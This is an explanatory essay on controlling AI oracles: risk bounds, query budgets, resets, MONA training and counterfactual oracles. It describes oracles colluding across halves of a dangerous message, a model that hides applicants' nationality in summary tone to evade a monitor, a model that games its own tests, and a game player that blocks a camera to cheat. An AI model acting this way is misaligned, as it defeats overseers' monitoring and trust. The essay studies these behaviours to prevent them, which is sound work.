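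Allowing for flawed reasoning can raise the bound considerably. Suppose the research group calculates δ as one in a million but thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its reasoning is flawed, and that if it is, each compound has a 1 in 100 chance of causing disaster. The possible flaw adds ten in a million, so the true δ is about 11 in a million. For a list of 32 compounds, the limit mδ rises from 0.003% to 0.035%, and for 1,024 it rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. If all the estimates rest on the same argument, the group can lower the limit for 1,024 compounds to 0.2%, the sum of the 0.1% chance that the argument is flawed and the original 0.1% bound. Shortening the list to below a few dozen answers would still help, but with longer lists the group would gain more by checking its reasoning.

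A program might eventually supply better estimates. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes estimators that, with more computing power, approach the correct probability given the available data. He says it is an open problem how to avoid underestimating harm without massively overestimating it. An overestimate is safer, but it can make a list useless. If the program put δ at 1 in 1,000 for every compound, the bound for the full list would exceed 100%.

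### One bit between two futures

Even a one-bit answer can carry enormous stakes. Suppose a health ministry asks whether to merge all its hospitals' record systems into one, and each of the two options has a 10% chance of ending in disaster. If the ministry tossed a coin, the risk would be 10%. A hostile oracle that knew which option would fail could raise it to as much as 20%. The bound holds, but it gives little comfort because δ, the risk from a random choice, was already high.

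According to *Information theoretic boxing of superintelligences*, Touchette and Lloyd showed in control theory that each bit a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's entropy (a measure of uncertainty about its state) by at most one extra bit. Reducing entropy by one bit is roughly equivalent to halving the number of equally likely outcomes. Entropy does not measure how good those outcomes are, so the remaining half could contain all the disasters, and the result does not limit how much harm one bit can do.

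A commenter on *Contest* described a case in which the oracle would have a motive to choose badly. Suppose a hostile AI is about to emerge, and one of the listed actions would stop it. If the hostile AI would give the oracle its maximum reward, the oracle will recommend an action that would not stop it. Almost every answer on such a list leads to disaster, so an honest estimate of δ could not be small. Before asking any question of this kind, the people in charge can check whether they would be willing to pick from the list at random. The ministry would probably refuse to decide on its record system by tossing a coin, and if so, it should not rely on a one-bit answer from an oracle it does not trust.

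## Limiting the number of questions and the memory between them

The bound on a short list covers a single answer, but people usually ask more than one question. Suppose a hospital asks an oracle whether it can shut down backup generator A for repairs this week, and the oracle replies "yes". That answer is safe because generator B still works. The hospital then asks about generator B and gets "yes" again. The second answer would also have been safe alone, but if the hospital acts on both, it has no backup power.

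Armstrong and O'Rourke make the general point using the list of permitted answers, L. Even if people have checked every answer in L, two questions produce a pair of answers from L × L, the set of all possible pairs, and checking each answer separately does not check the pairs. In the hospital's case, "yes" and "no" make four pairs, one of which is dangerous.

### Two oracles with half an answer each

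In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, designers are confident that no five-bit message is dangerous, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. They ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Neither oracle could send a dangerous ten-bit message alone, but each could supply half of one. If reading that message led people to release both oracles, each would earn more reward than it could by answering honestly.

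The oracles might manage this without any contact. Two copies of the same program, given the same question, could each work out which dangerous message the other would choose.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to finish with the first oracle before starting the second. The designers verify the first half of the answer, reward the first oracle and terminate it, so it can gain nothing from the second oracle's reply. If its reward were still pending when the second oracle replied, a release could raise that reward, and the first oracle might have reason to send half of a dangerous message.

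Only some questions allow this. Suppose one of a hospital's 1,024 vials of a drug is contaminated, and the vials sit in 32 boxes of 32. The first oracle names a box. A laboratory mixes a drop from every vial in that box and tests the mixture to check the answer. The hospital then rewards and terminates the first oracle and asks the second which of the 32 vials to throw away. The research group with 1,024 compounds has no such test. If an oracle replied that the best compound was among the first 32, the group would have to run trials on all 1,024 to find out whether that was true. It would need both halves of the answer before it could judge either, which gives the oracles a chance to collude.

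The check also has to leave the oracle few acceptable answers. If three boxes contained contaminated vials, the first oracle could name any of them and pass the check, so it could still send one of three messages.

### How quickly the guarantee runs out

The union bound extends to several answers if we treat each possible sequence as one entry on a much longer list. With m permitted answers and k questions, there are mᵏ sequences. If each has a probability of at most δ of leading to disaster, the total risk is at most mᵏδ. For yes-or-no questions, with δ at one in a million, the limit rises like this:

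| Yes-or-no answers | Possible sequences | Upper limit on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 in a million |
| 5 | 32 | 32 in a million |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3.3% |
| 19 | 524,288 | 52% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | none |

At 20 answers the formula gives about 105%, which guarantees nothing. Designers can also use the formula to decide how many questions to allow. If they will accept a risk of one in 10,000, they can allow 100 answer sequences. That is enough for six yes-or-no questions, which have 64 sequences, but not for seven, which have 128. If each answer is a name from a list of 32, they can ask only one question.

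An estimate of δ is also harder to defend for sequences. The hospital can think through four pairs of answers about its generators. Nobody can examine a million sequences one by one, so the estimate has to come from a general argument about what 20 bits could do.

The limit on total risk is far lower if the dangers do not combine. Suppose the hospital writes all 20 questions in advance, each answer has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, and no disaster requires more than one answer. There are only 40 possible answers, two for each question, so the total risk is at most 40 in a million. If instead each answer determines what the hospital asks next, there are 1,048,575 different questions it might reach, and a hostile oracle could steer the hospital towards the most dangerous one.

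Checking each answer limits the risk even when the next question depends on that answer. Suppose every question has one correct answer, and the hospital verifies each reply and stops at the first wrong one. Either all 20 replies are correct, or the first error comes at one of 20 places. The oracle can therefore produce only 21 sequences, and the risk is at most 21 in a million, provided the estimate of δ holds whatever the correct answers are.

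A query budget should also limit the total number of questions asked by everyone who might combine their answers. If fifty hospitals each ask the same oracle 20 yes-or-no questions and share the replies, they receive 1,000 bits in total.

### What episodic reward and resets each prevent

The bounds above hold even for an oracle that is trying to do harm. Episodic reward and resets are meant to stop the oracle from planning across several questions. Episodic reward removes a motive for such plans, and resets remove the memory they might rely on.

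An oracle that earns one point for each correct answer, and whose training favours a high total for the year, gains from anything that makes future questions easier. If a hospital asks which records system to buy, the oracle might recommend the simplest one because questions about it will be easy to answer. With an episodic reward, the oracle can earn at most one point for its recommendation, whatever the hospital asks next month. Armstrong and O'Rourke compare a single oracle rewarded over many questions to many oracles with one question each, so long-term planning and collusion are much the same problem.

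*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* lists resetting the oracle after every question as a control against long-term social engineering. The reset would erase what the oracle had learned about its readers, such as that a hospital director never challenges a confident answer. But it does not change the oracle's goals. If those goals include outcomes next year, the oracle can still choose today's answer for its effects on them.

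A stateless system keeps nothing from one question to the next, so operators have nothing to erase. A language model is nearly stateless because its parameters stay fixed during a conversation. The chat program makes the model appear to remember by sending it the earlier messages with each new one, so deleting those messages resets it. Training can also carry information forward. If operators use Monday's reward to adjust the parameters, Monday's answer changes Tuesday's oracle. To avoid this, they can finish training before they ask any question that matters and keep the parameters fixed afterward.

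The investor's year-long wait between questions also guards against collusion. If she asked a new question every month, twelve episodes would be open at once, and the oracles could collude just as two 5-bit oracles could.

### Whether a yes-or-no oracle could spell out a plan

Could an oracle that replies only "yes" or "no" still be dangerous if people ask it enough questions? An informal argument that it could starts from a superintelligent oracle with a goal of its own:

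1. The oracle answers correctly for a long time, and people come to trust it.
2. It finds a procedure that people could carry out and that would achieve its goal.
3. A finite string of 0s and 1s can encode any such procedure.
4. Yes-or-no answers can convey any such string, one bit at a time.
5. People act on the answers without seeing the whole plan, and so carry out the procedure.

Steps 3 and 4 are correct, but step 5 does not follow from them. A string of yeses and noes does nothing until somebody decodes it into instructions. People would have to ask "is the next bit a 1?" about 8,000 times to get even a one-kilobyte program. A research group that wants to know which compounds are toxic has no reason to do this. Someone who wanted a harmful program might, but the harmful goal would then be the user's, and the yes-or-no rule would only slow that user down.

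A weaker version of the argument doesn't require any decoding. What people do and ask next depends on the last answer, so a hostile oracle can steer them down any path that their questions leave open. Twenty yes-or-no answers can select one of about a million paths, and the bound for sequences measures this danger.

With a query budget of 20, the oracle could send only 20 of the 8,000 bits. Episodic reward removes the motive for step 1, because an oracle rewarded only for today's answer gains nothing from people's trust next year. If people fix their questions in advance, the oracle cannot steer them towards a particular question, although it can still influence what they do. Resets give limited protection, because a freshly reset oracle could work out the same string again from the start and infer from the question "is bit 57 a 1?" how far the message has got.

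The argument is weak as a prediction about careful users, but it shows that short answers give little protection unless their number is limited. It also relies heavily on episodic reward, which training may not reliably instil.

### Training a system to optimise one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested a training method with a similar aim in *MONA*. They wanted to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, and they were concerned with hacks that require at least two steps. Two oracles that each send half of a dangerous message fit this description.

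In ordinary reinforcement learning, training gives an early action credit for rewards that arrive later. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", gives each action credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's approval, which is an estimate of how useful the action will be later. If r(i) is the reward at step i, a(i) is the approval and T is the last step, then

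ordinary training maximises r(i) + r(i+1) + … + r(T)

MONA maximises r(i) + a(i).

MONA in effect makes each step its own episode. The system can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

One of the three experiments closely resembles the case of the two oracles. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, read an invented loan application and wrote a summary that was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. Another model acted as a monitor and penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the "correct" decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that used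 it could average 1.

Ordinary training took the model well above 0.4, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. In one example, it described the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application and kept the correct decision the same, and the model's score fell sharply. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. The researchers trained five models with each method and got the same pattern.

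They also gave the summaries to an untrained copy of the model to see whether it would make the same decisions. Early in ordinary training, the tone influenced the untrained copy almost as much as the trained model. Later, the trained model became better than the copy at reading the hidden signal. Something like a private code had developed between the two steps, although nobody had told the model to create one.

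In the second experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for writing correct tests and for passing them, but not for how thorough the tests were. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the models trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on tests they had not written.

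The third experiment was a simple game on a four-by-four grid. The player should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees this happen. A player can cheat by pushing one box in front of the camera and then pushing both boxes into the hole. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final rates for the original methods from data that Google DeepMind had released, and added a new version of his own:

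| Training method | Played as intended | Blocked the camera and cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 11.9% | 0.0% |

The ideal approval came from a program that already played the game perfectly. Heath replaced it with classifiers that learned from examples to predict whether a move would lead to good play or cheating, which is closer to what a real overseer could offer. His players did not cheat, but they rarely played as intended. He trained them for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. As Heath points out, a player that fails at everything has no chance to cheat, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

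#### The cost in performance

In the loan experiment, MONA gave up as much as 0.6 points of reward per application, but the researchers did not want the model to earn those points. In other tasks, MONA could give up performance that people do want. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to find such a move, because no human overseer would have approved of it beforehand. They prove that MONA does at least as well as an expert if the approval correctly values each action on the assumption that the expert takes over afterwards. MONA can therefore improve on imitation, but it will tend to miss good strategies that the overseer cannot understand. In early 2025, they did not recommend it for existing systems, where they thought better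 monitoring was enough.

The approval must also not depend on the action's results. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as the approval for the summary. The model went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries.

This is awkward for low-bandwidth oracles, whose reward often depends entirely on what happens after they answer. Designers have to choose between waiting for results and relying on someone's judgement, unless they can check the answer quickly.

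MONA does not address single misleading answers, such as one that flatters the reader. It also does not guarantee that a system will never follow a multi-step plan. It removes the reward for such plans, but Farquhar and colleagues note that a system may have acquired the tendency to follow them from another part of its training.

### Conversation limits in deployed chat systems

Companies have also limited how long people can talk to their chatbots, although they gave reliability as the reason. In February 2023, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced that its search chatbot would accept at most 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its reply. The announcement said that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model, that most users found what they wanted within 5 turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Engadget's *Microsoft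 limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* connected the change to users' reports of odd and even disturbing behaviour.

My TechDecisions reported that Microsoft soon raised the session limit to six turns and planned to allow 100 turns a day. The company had found that in sessions of more than 15 questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or adopt a tone its designers had not intended. The context was cleared after each session, so the policy combined a query budget with a reset.

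#### Safety caps and cost caps

A session limit with a reset stops a conversation before it can go far wrong. The daily limit did little to prevent confusion, because it still allowed ten fresh sessions of five turns each, but it did restrict how much computing one person could use. Microsoft gave the same reason for both limits, so it is an inference that the daily limit was partly about cost.

A cap's purpose is often clear from how it works. If customers can pay for more messages, or can continue the same conversation when their allowance renews, the cap controls cost. A safety cap would apply to every customer equally and would end the conversation. Even a safety cap like Bing's is far too loose to keep the risk bound useful, because five replies in ordinary prose can carry thousands of bits and the bound stops being useful at 20 bits.

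#### How reliability falls over several turns

Later experiments support Microsoft's explanation that long sessions confuse the model. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split 600 complete instructions, for tasks such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems, into small pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance was 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording was not the main problem.

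The models became much less consistent. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad ones (the 10th). The good runs were only 16% worse than with a complete instruction, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the problem appeared as soon as the instruction was spread over two turns.

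The models tended to guess at missing details, attempt a full answer too early and then rely on that attempt even after the user had supplied information that contradicted it. The transcript was a form of memory that made their answers worse. Reminders helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 when it received the complete instruction at once and 59.1 when it received the instruction in pieces. It scored 65.3 if the user repeated all the earlier pieces at every turn, and 76.6 if the user restated everything in one final message.

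These results suggest that people may lose less than expected when limited to one question, at least if they can write down everything relevant before they ask. The results apply to conversations in which the user starts with an incomplete request, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models misinterpret what the user wants rather than lose ability. They report that a method for addressing this problem substantially reduces the drop in performance in a range of models. If they are right, better models may remove confusion as a reason to keep conversations short, but the risk from combined answers will remain.

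#### Safeguards in long conversations

Safety training can weaken over a long conversation too. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old said that ChatGPT had assisted in his suicide. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* quotes a spokesperson for OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, as saying that safeguards such as referrals to crisis helplines work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. ChatGPT can also refer to earlier conversations, so starting a new one is no longer a full reset. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) says this ability makes consistent protection harder still.

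OpenAI responded mainly by changing how the model behaves. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Mental Health Safeguards for ChatGPT* describes added reminders to take a break during long chats, but users can continue after seeing one. According to The Decoder, OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, difficult conversations. The company measured this itself, and the figure covers sensitive conversations about mental health, so it doesn't show how the model would handle other kinds of long exchange.

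OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced updates that help the model notice when a risk emerges gradually, through subtle or changing cues. Neither these updates nor the break reminders set a maximum number of turns. The updates also depend on context that a strict reset would erase. A person's first and tenth messages may each give no cause for concern but together show that the person is in danger, which an oracle that forgot each message would miss.

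Designers could resolve the conflict by keeping the record outside the oracle. A separate program or a person could review the whole series of questions and answers, while the oracle receives only the current question. That reviewer could have noticed that the hospital was about to shut down both its generators.

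## Rewarding only answers that nobody reads

Unlike limits on the size and number of answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, changes the oracle's reasons for giving an answer. The oracle earns a reward only when nobody sees its answer and a program scores it automatically, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. Its answers can be as long as users like.

### How one forecast works

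Suppose an investor wants to know what profit a company will make next quarter.

1. She writes the question and names the source, such as the company's accounts, from which a program will later take the true figure.
2. The oracle gives its forecast. A locked recorder stores it, and nobody sees it yet.
3. A random draw decides whether to erase the forecast. The chance of erasure might be 1 in 100.
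4. If the draw erases the forecast, nobody ever reads it. The program waits for the accounts, scores the forecast against the true profit and gives the oracle that score as its reward. The episode then ends.
5. If the draw spares the forecast, operators stop the oracle at once with a reward of zero. Only then does the investor read what it wrote.

An erasure event is the random event in step 4, in which an answer is hidden from people and used only for scoring. On average the investor reads 99 forecasts out of 100, and the oracle earns no reward for those. Even if a message persuaded her to release the oracle, she would do so only after that episode had ended with a reward of zero.

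The oracle must not know the result of the draw when it answers. If it knew that the investor would read a forecast, every possible forecast would receive zero reward, so the oracle would have no reason to prefer an accurate one.

### Scoring an unread forecast

The program in step 4 needs a proper scoring rule. This is a formula for scoring forecasts under which reporting one's true expectation earns the best expected score, provided the report does not affect the outcome. A common choice is the squared error with a minus sign:

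S(F, o) = −(F − o)²

Here F is the true value and o is the forecast. Suppose the profit has a 60% chance of being 0 and a 40% chance of being 10, so its expected value is 4. A forecast of 4 has an expected score of −24, compared with −40 for a forecast of 0 and −60 for a forecast of 10. If the program subtracted the size of the error instead of its square, the honest forecast of 4 would no longer score best, because its expected score would be −4.8 and that of a forecast of 0 would be −4.

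Armstrong and O'Rourke give a whole family of proper scoring rules. For any smooth curve g that bends upward,

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) · g′(o)

This score is the height, at F, of the tangent to the curve at o. The expected score is the height of that tangent at E(F), the expected value of F. Because the curve bends upward, every tangent lies below it except at the point of contact. The oracle therefore maximizes its expected score by forecasting o = E(F), where the tangent meets the curve at E(F).

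The oracle's reward adds one factor to the score:

R = I_E · S(F, o)

I_E equals 1 if the erasure event E happens and 0 if it does not. The expected reward is therefore the probability of erasure multiplied by the expected score given erasure. The oracle cannot change that probability, so it does best by maximising the expected score given erasure. When nobody reads the forecast, the forecast cannot affect the profit, and the condition in the definition of a proper scoring rule holds. The best answer is

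o = E(F | E),

the expected profit given that nobody reads the forecast. This is true whether the erasure rate is 1% or 50%.

The derivation fails if the oracle can influence the draw, so the random number has to come from a source it cannot affect. Squared-error scores are never above zero, so an oracle that could prevent erasures would gain by doing so. Adding 1,000 to every score would leave the best forecast unchanged but would give the oracle a reason to cause erasures instead.

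The same method works for questions that ask which outcome is most likely. The oracle names an outcome and gives its probability. Plain squared error would be a bad rule here, because the oracle could get a perfect score by naming an impossible outcome and giving it a probability of 0. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a curve g that both rises and bends upward, such as g(o) = o². An honest oracle then has an expected score of 0.25 for naming an outcome with a 50% chance but only 0.04 for one with a 20% chance, so it names the most likely outcome.

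### Which incentive the draw removes

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019) analyses the design by drawing arrows from causes to effects. For an ordinary oracle, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer and react. Another runs from the state of the world to the reward, because the reward depends on whether the answer turns out to be correct. The paper proves that a system making a single decision can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the reward. An ordinary oracle therefore has both a reason to influence the world and a means of doing so. For example, if investors trust the oracle, its forecast that a company will go bankrupt could cause a panic that makes the forecast correct.

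The counterfactual oracle always lacks one of the two arrows:

| Situation | Answer affects the world | World affects the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oracle | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer read | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer erased | No | Yes |

The oracle has no incentive to influence people who read its answer. When the draw erases the answer, the incentive remains but the oracle can't act on it, as long as the diagram shows every route by which it could affect the world. A flaw in the recorder or the scoring program would be another route, and the oracle would have a reason to use it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such diagrams may only approximate reality and that an agent might find a way to tamper with its reward.

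### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Its input was a list of 26 digits, all zeros except for a 1 that marked the company. If the draw erased the forecast, company number *i* made a profit of 26 − *i*, so profits ranged from 25 down to 0. If people read the forecast, the company made 70% of that baseline profit plus 60% of the network's forecast.

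Company 20 has a baseline profit of 6. This is how three possible forecasts for it would turn out:

| Forecast | Profit if nobody reads it | Squared error | Profit if people read it | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 7.8 | 3.24 |
| 7.8 | 6 | 3.24 | 8.88 | 1.17 |
| 10.5 | 6 | 20.25 | 10.5 | 0 |

Publishing a forecast of 6 raises the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. Forecasting 7.8 instead would also be wrong, because people would react to that number too. Only a forecast of 10.5 would still be correct after people reacted to it.

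The network learned only from erased episodes. Its error fell to zero in those episodes but not on the forecasts that people read, because it was still predicting what would have happened if nobody had read them. Under the reaction rule, a perfect counterfactual forecast is too low by 30% of the baseline. If each company comes up equally often, the average squared error on published forecasts should therefore settle at about 19. An oracle rewarded for being right after publication would have done best by forecasting 10.5 for company 20, which would have raised the company's profit by 75%.

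The experiment illustrates the definition but is a weak safety test, because the network could only output a number and the researchers had fixed in advance how people would react to it. The experiment does show that an oracle with no incentive to influence people can still influence them, since the network's honest forecast of 6 changed the company's profit.

### What erasures cost

The oracle learns only from answers that nobody reads. At an erasure rate of 1%, it takes about 50,000 questions to collect 500 training examples. At a rate of 50%, it would take only 1,000, but the investor would lose half her forecasts. Training must also ignore the episodes in which people read the answer. Those episodes always give zero reward, so if training treated that reward as a measure of accuracy, 99 of every 100 examples at the 1% rate would contain no information about accuracy. The network in the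 experiment received no feedback from those episodes.

Episodes in which the answer is erased are also slow. If the question is about quarterly profits, the episode lasts until the company publishes its accounts, whereas an episode in which someone reads the answer ends immediately, so operators can start the next oracle.

The program can score an answer only against what happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if people test the treatment even after an erasure. If the research group asked about compound 417 and the draw erased the reply, it would have to pay for a trial of 417 without knowing whether the oracle had recommended it. If it skipped the trial, the program would have no result to score the answer against, and the oracle would have no incentive to be accurate about 417 when the group did read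 its answer.

#### Asking again after an erasure

An investor who has just lost a forecast will be tempted to put the same question to a second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this because it could distort the first oracle's forecast. For company 20, the second oracle would predict 6, and people would probably read that, so the profit would be 7.8. The first oracle could foresee this and would predict nearly 7.8, instead of the profit in a world without a published forecast.

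If the investor kept asking until she could read an answer, every oracle would base its answer on the prediction that she would read a later one. Its best answer would then be 10.5, so repeated questions would bring back the self-confirming forecast that the design was meant to avoid. A service that sells forecasts could pay customers compensation for erased answers, but it could not let them ask again.

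The same problem can arise when several organisations each ask only once. A commenter on a 2019 forum post by Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, imagined many groups that each have a counterfactual oracle with its own random draw. When one group's draw erases a forecast, people can still read the others. Suppose two funds ask about company 20 and each erases 1% of its forecasts. If people react to a single published forecast as they did in the experiment, each oracle does best by predicting about 10.4. The commenter proposed that the groups coordinate their draws so that all the forecasts are erased together, but competing funds would have little reason to agree.

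### Whether this is just supervised learning

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) describes the design as a form of supervised learning, the ordinary method of training a program on questions paired with correct answers. The erased episodes are the training examples. People may look at the question while they work out the correct answer, but not at what the oracle wrote. "Online" means that training continues while the system is in use.

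Training the oracle on old records and then freezing its parameters would be simpler, but the records go out of date as the world changes. They also come from a time when nobody was reading the oracle's forecasts. Rubi and Johannes distinguish factual oracles, which predict what will really happen, from counterfactual ones, and an oracle trained only on historical data might turn out to be either. For company 20, a factual oracle would forecast 10.5 and a counterfactual one 6, but both would fit the old records equally well. Random erasures separate the two kinds, because a forecast of 10.5 earns −20.25 whenever the draw erases it.

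*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes the same random selection under another name. Any question can become a training example, and the choice is made after the system has responded. As long as the system cannot predict the choice, its training questions cannot differ systematically from the questions it answers in use. Good behaviour on the erased questions is therefore evidence of how the system will behave on the others.

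The sample size limits the evidence. After 500 erased answers with no serious fault, the true rate of serious faults could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, nearly 300 of the 49,500 answers that people had read by then would be seriously faulty. Random checking is good at finding common errors, but it could easily miss a single disastrous answer.

### Whether training would produce such an oracle

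The derivation of E(F | E) assumes that the oracle maximises only its reward for the current episode. If it also valued the success of later copies of itself, it would have a reason to put a manipulative message in its answer, because people will probably read the answer. Receiving zero reward when the answer is read would not discourage this, since the message could still affect later episodes.

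The discussion under Dai's post includes an example of how such a system might arise. A training program replaces a network's parameters with random ones after every failed episode and leaves them alone after every success. Although the program judges each episode separately, the networks that survive a long run are those whose behaviour also makes later episodes succeed, by whatever means. Standard training adjusts parameters gradually to reduce the current error and has no obvious mechanism of this kind. One participant said that most commonly used algorithms more or less end up optimising each episode separately. Another thought that systems with longer-term aims might appear anyway, because they could be simpler or easier for training to find. Google DeepMind's loan experiment gives some support to the first view, since the model did not learn to pass hidden signals between steps under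 MONA.

Dai at first believed that a protected memory and a simple comparison between forecast and result would rule out cheating. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, replied that the comparison takes place in a physical machine, which a capable system might be able to affect. Dai came to think the problem was harder than he had supposed. One system might try to make its forecast match the result, while another might try to make the machine register a perfect score. They would behave identically in any episode without cheating, so designers could not tell them apart by their scores. Even the first system might try to change the result to fit its forecast if it escaped its box. Designers would need a system that ignores any influence it has over the result, which Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent". He thought it was wrong or misleading for Armstrong and O'Rourke to describe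 their designs as safe and useful.

A less serious worry is that people might read a dangerous message that an untrained oracle produced by accident, since they read most of its early answers too. A random string of characters is very unlikely to persuade anyone, and training does not favour such messages. Operators could also erase every answer until the oracle became reasonably accurate.

### Messages from a future hostile system

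Long answers create a different danger when people ask the oracle to predict a text. Suppose a laboratory asks for the most important computer science paper of the next ten years. The oracle predicts the paper that would appear if nobody read its answer. If a hostile AI takes power in that time, it might write the paper, and it could design the paper so that anyone who read it today would build the hostile AI much sooner. An honest oracle would reproduce the paper as accurately as it could, and the scoring program would reward it for doing so.

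The hostile AI might also influence the oracle through its reward. Dai points out that if a hostile agent will control the oracle's reward signal, the oracle may do best by giving an answer that serves that agent. But the agent could reward the oracle only in a world where the draw had erased the answer before anyone read it, and would benefit only in another possible world, where the draw went the other way. Decision theorists disagree about whether a rational agent would give the reward under those conditions. The planted paper raises the same question, because the hostile AI would have to write it in a world where nobody had read the oracle's answer, and would gain from it only in the other one.

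Shorter forecasts reduce both risks. An oracle that predicts 30 days ahead can pass on a message only from an AI that will exist within 30 days. But a series of oracles could relay messages from further ahead. If a message led people to build the hostile AI 30 days early, an oracle running 30 days before that could pick up a message from the new date, and so on back to the present. Operators can prevent this by using no oracles for 30 days after any erasure. Each oracle predicts a world in which its own answer has just been erased, so that world would contain no messages from later oracles within its 30 days. With one question a day and an erasure rate of 1%, the operators would have to stop for 30 days after about every 100 days of use.

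All of this is speculative, and it matters much more for some questions than for others. A profit forecast with three significant figures carries about ten bits, which leaves little room for a message. A research paper from ten years in the future could easily contain one, so a cautious user would not ask for such a paper.

### A forecast for a world without the forecast

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) raises an objection that would apply even if the oracle worked perfectly. Someone who reads an answer knows that the draw did not erase it. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world". When the investor reads that company 20 will make 6, the company actually makes 7.8.

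For many questions, the world where the answer is read hardly differs from the world where it is erased. One person's forecast of next week's rainfall does not change the rain, and an investor with £1,000 barely affects a large company. For other questions, people want to know what would happen without the forecast. A hospital might ask how many flu patients it will admit in January to decide whether to run a vaccination campaign. If the oracle predicts 900 and the campaign cuts admissions to 700, the forecast still correctly gave the number of admissions to expect without a campaign, which is what the hospital needed to know. This works only if the hospital behaves normally after an erasure. If losing the forecast alarmed its managers into running the campaign anyway, the oracle would predict about 700, and the hospital might conclude that it did not need a campaign.

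The objection is strongest when readers react strongly and need to know what will happen after they react. A large fund cannot plan around a profit of 6 if its own purchases will raise that profit to 7.8. It could estimate its effect and correct the forecast, but it would need to know how everyone else will respond, and it may have consulted the oracle to find that out. Heitzig would have the oracle predict what happens after people read its answer. The answer must then be self-consistent, meaning that it is still correct after they react.

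## Answers that change the events they predict

A question is performative if its correct answer depends on which answer the oracle gives. "Will this bank suffer a run?" is performative, because depositors who read a high probability may withdraw their money. "Will it rain on Tuesday?" is not. Heitzig writes the condition for a self-consistent answer as

P(B | A, answer = p) = p

where B is the event, A is everything already known, and p is the probability that the oracle announces. If announcing a 30% chance of a run leaves the bank with a 30% chance of a run, the answer is self-consistent. If the announcement frightens depositors and raises the chance to 60%, it is not. (In the experiment with 26 companies, 10.5 was the self-consistent forecast for company 20.)

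### Whether such an answer exists

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that published economic forecasts defeat themselves, because people act on them and so change the economy. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied elections, replied that a correct public forecast is possible in principle (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*).

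A square graph is enough to show Simon's argument. The forecast runs from 0 to 1 along the bottom, and the resulting outcome runs from 0 to 1 up the side. On the diagonal, the outcome equals the forecast, so the forecast comes true. If the outcome never jumps as the forecast changes, its curve is unbroken from the left edge to the right. The curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

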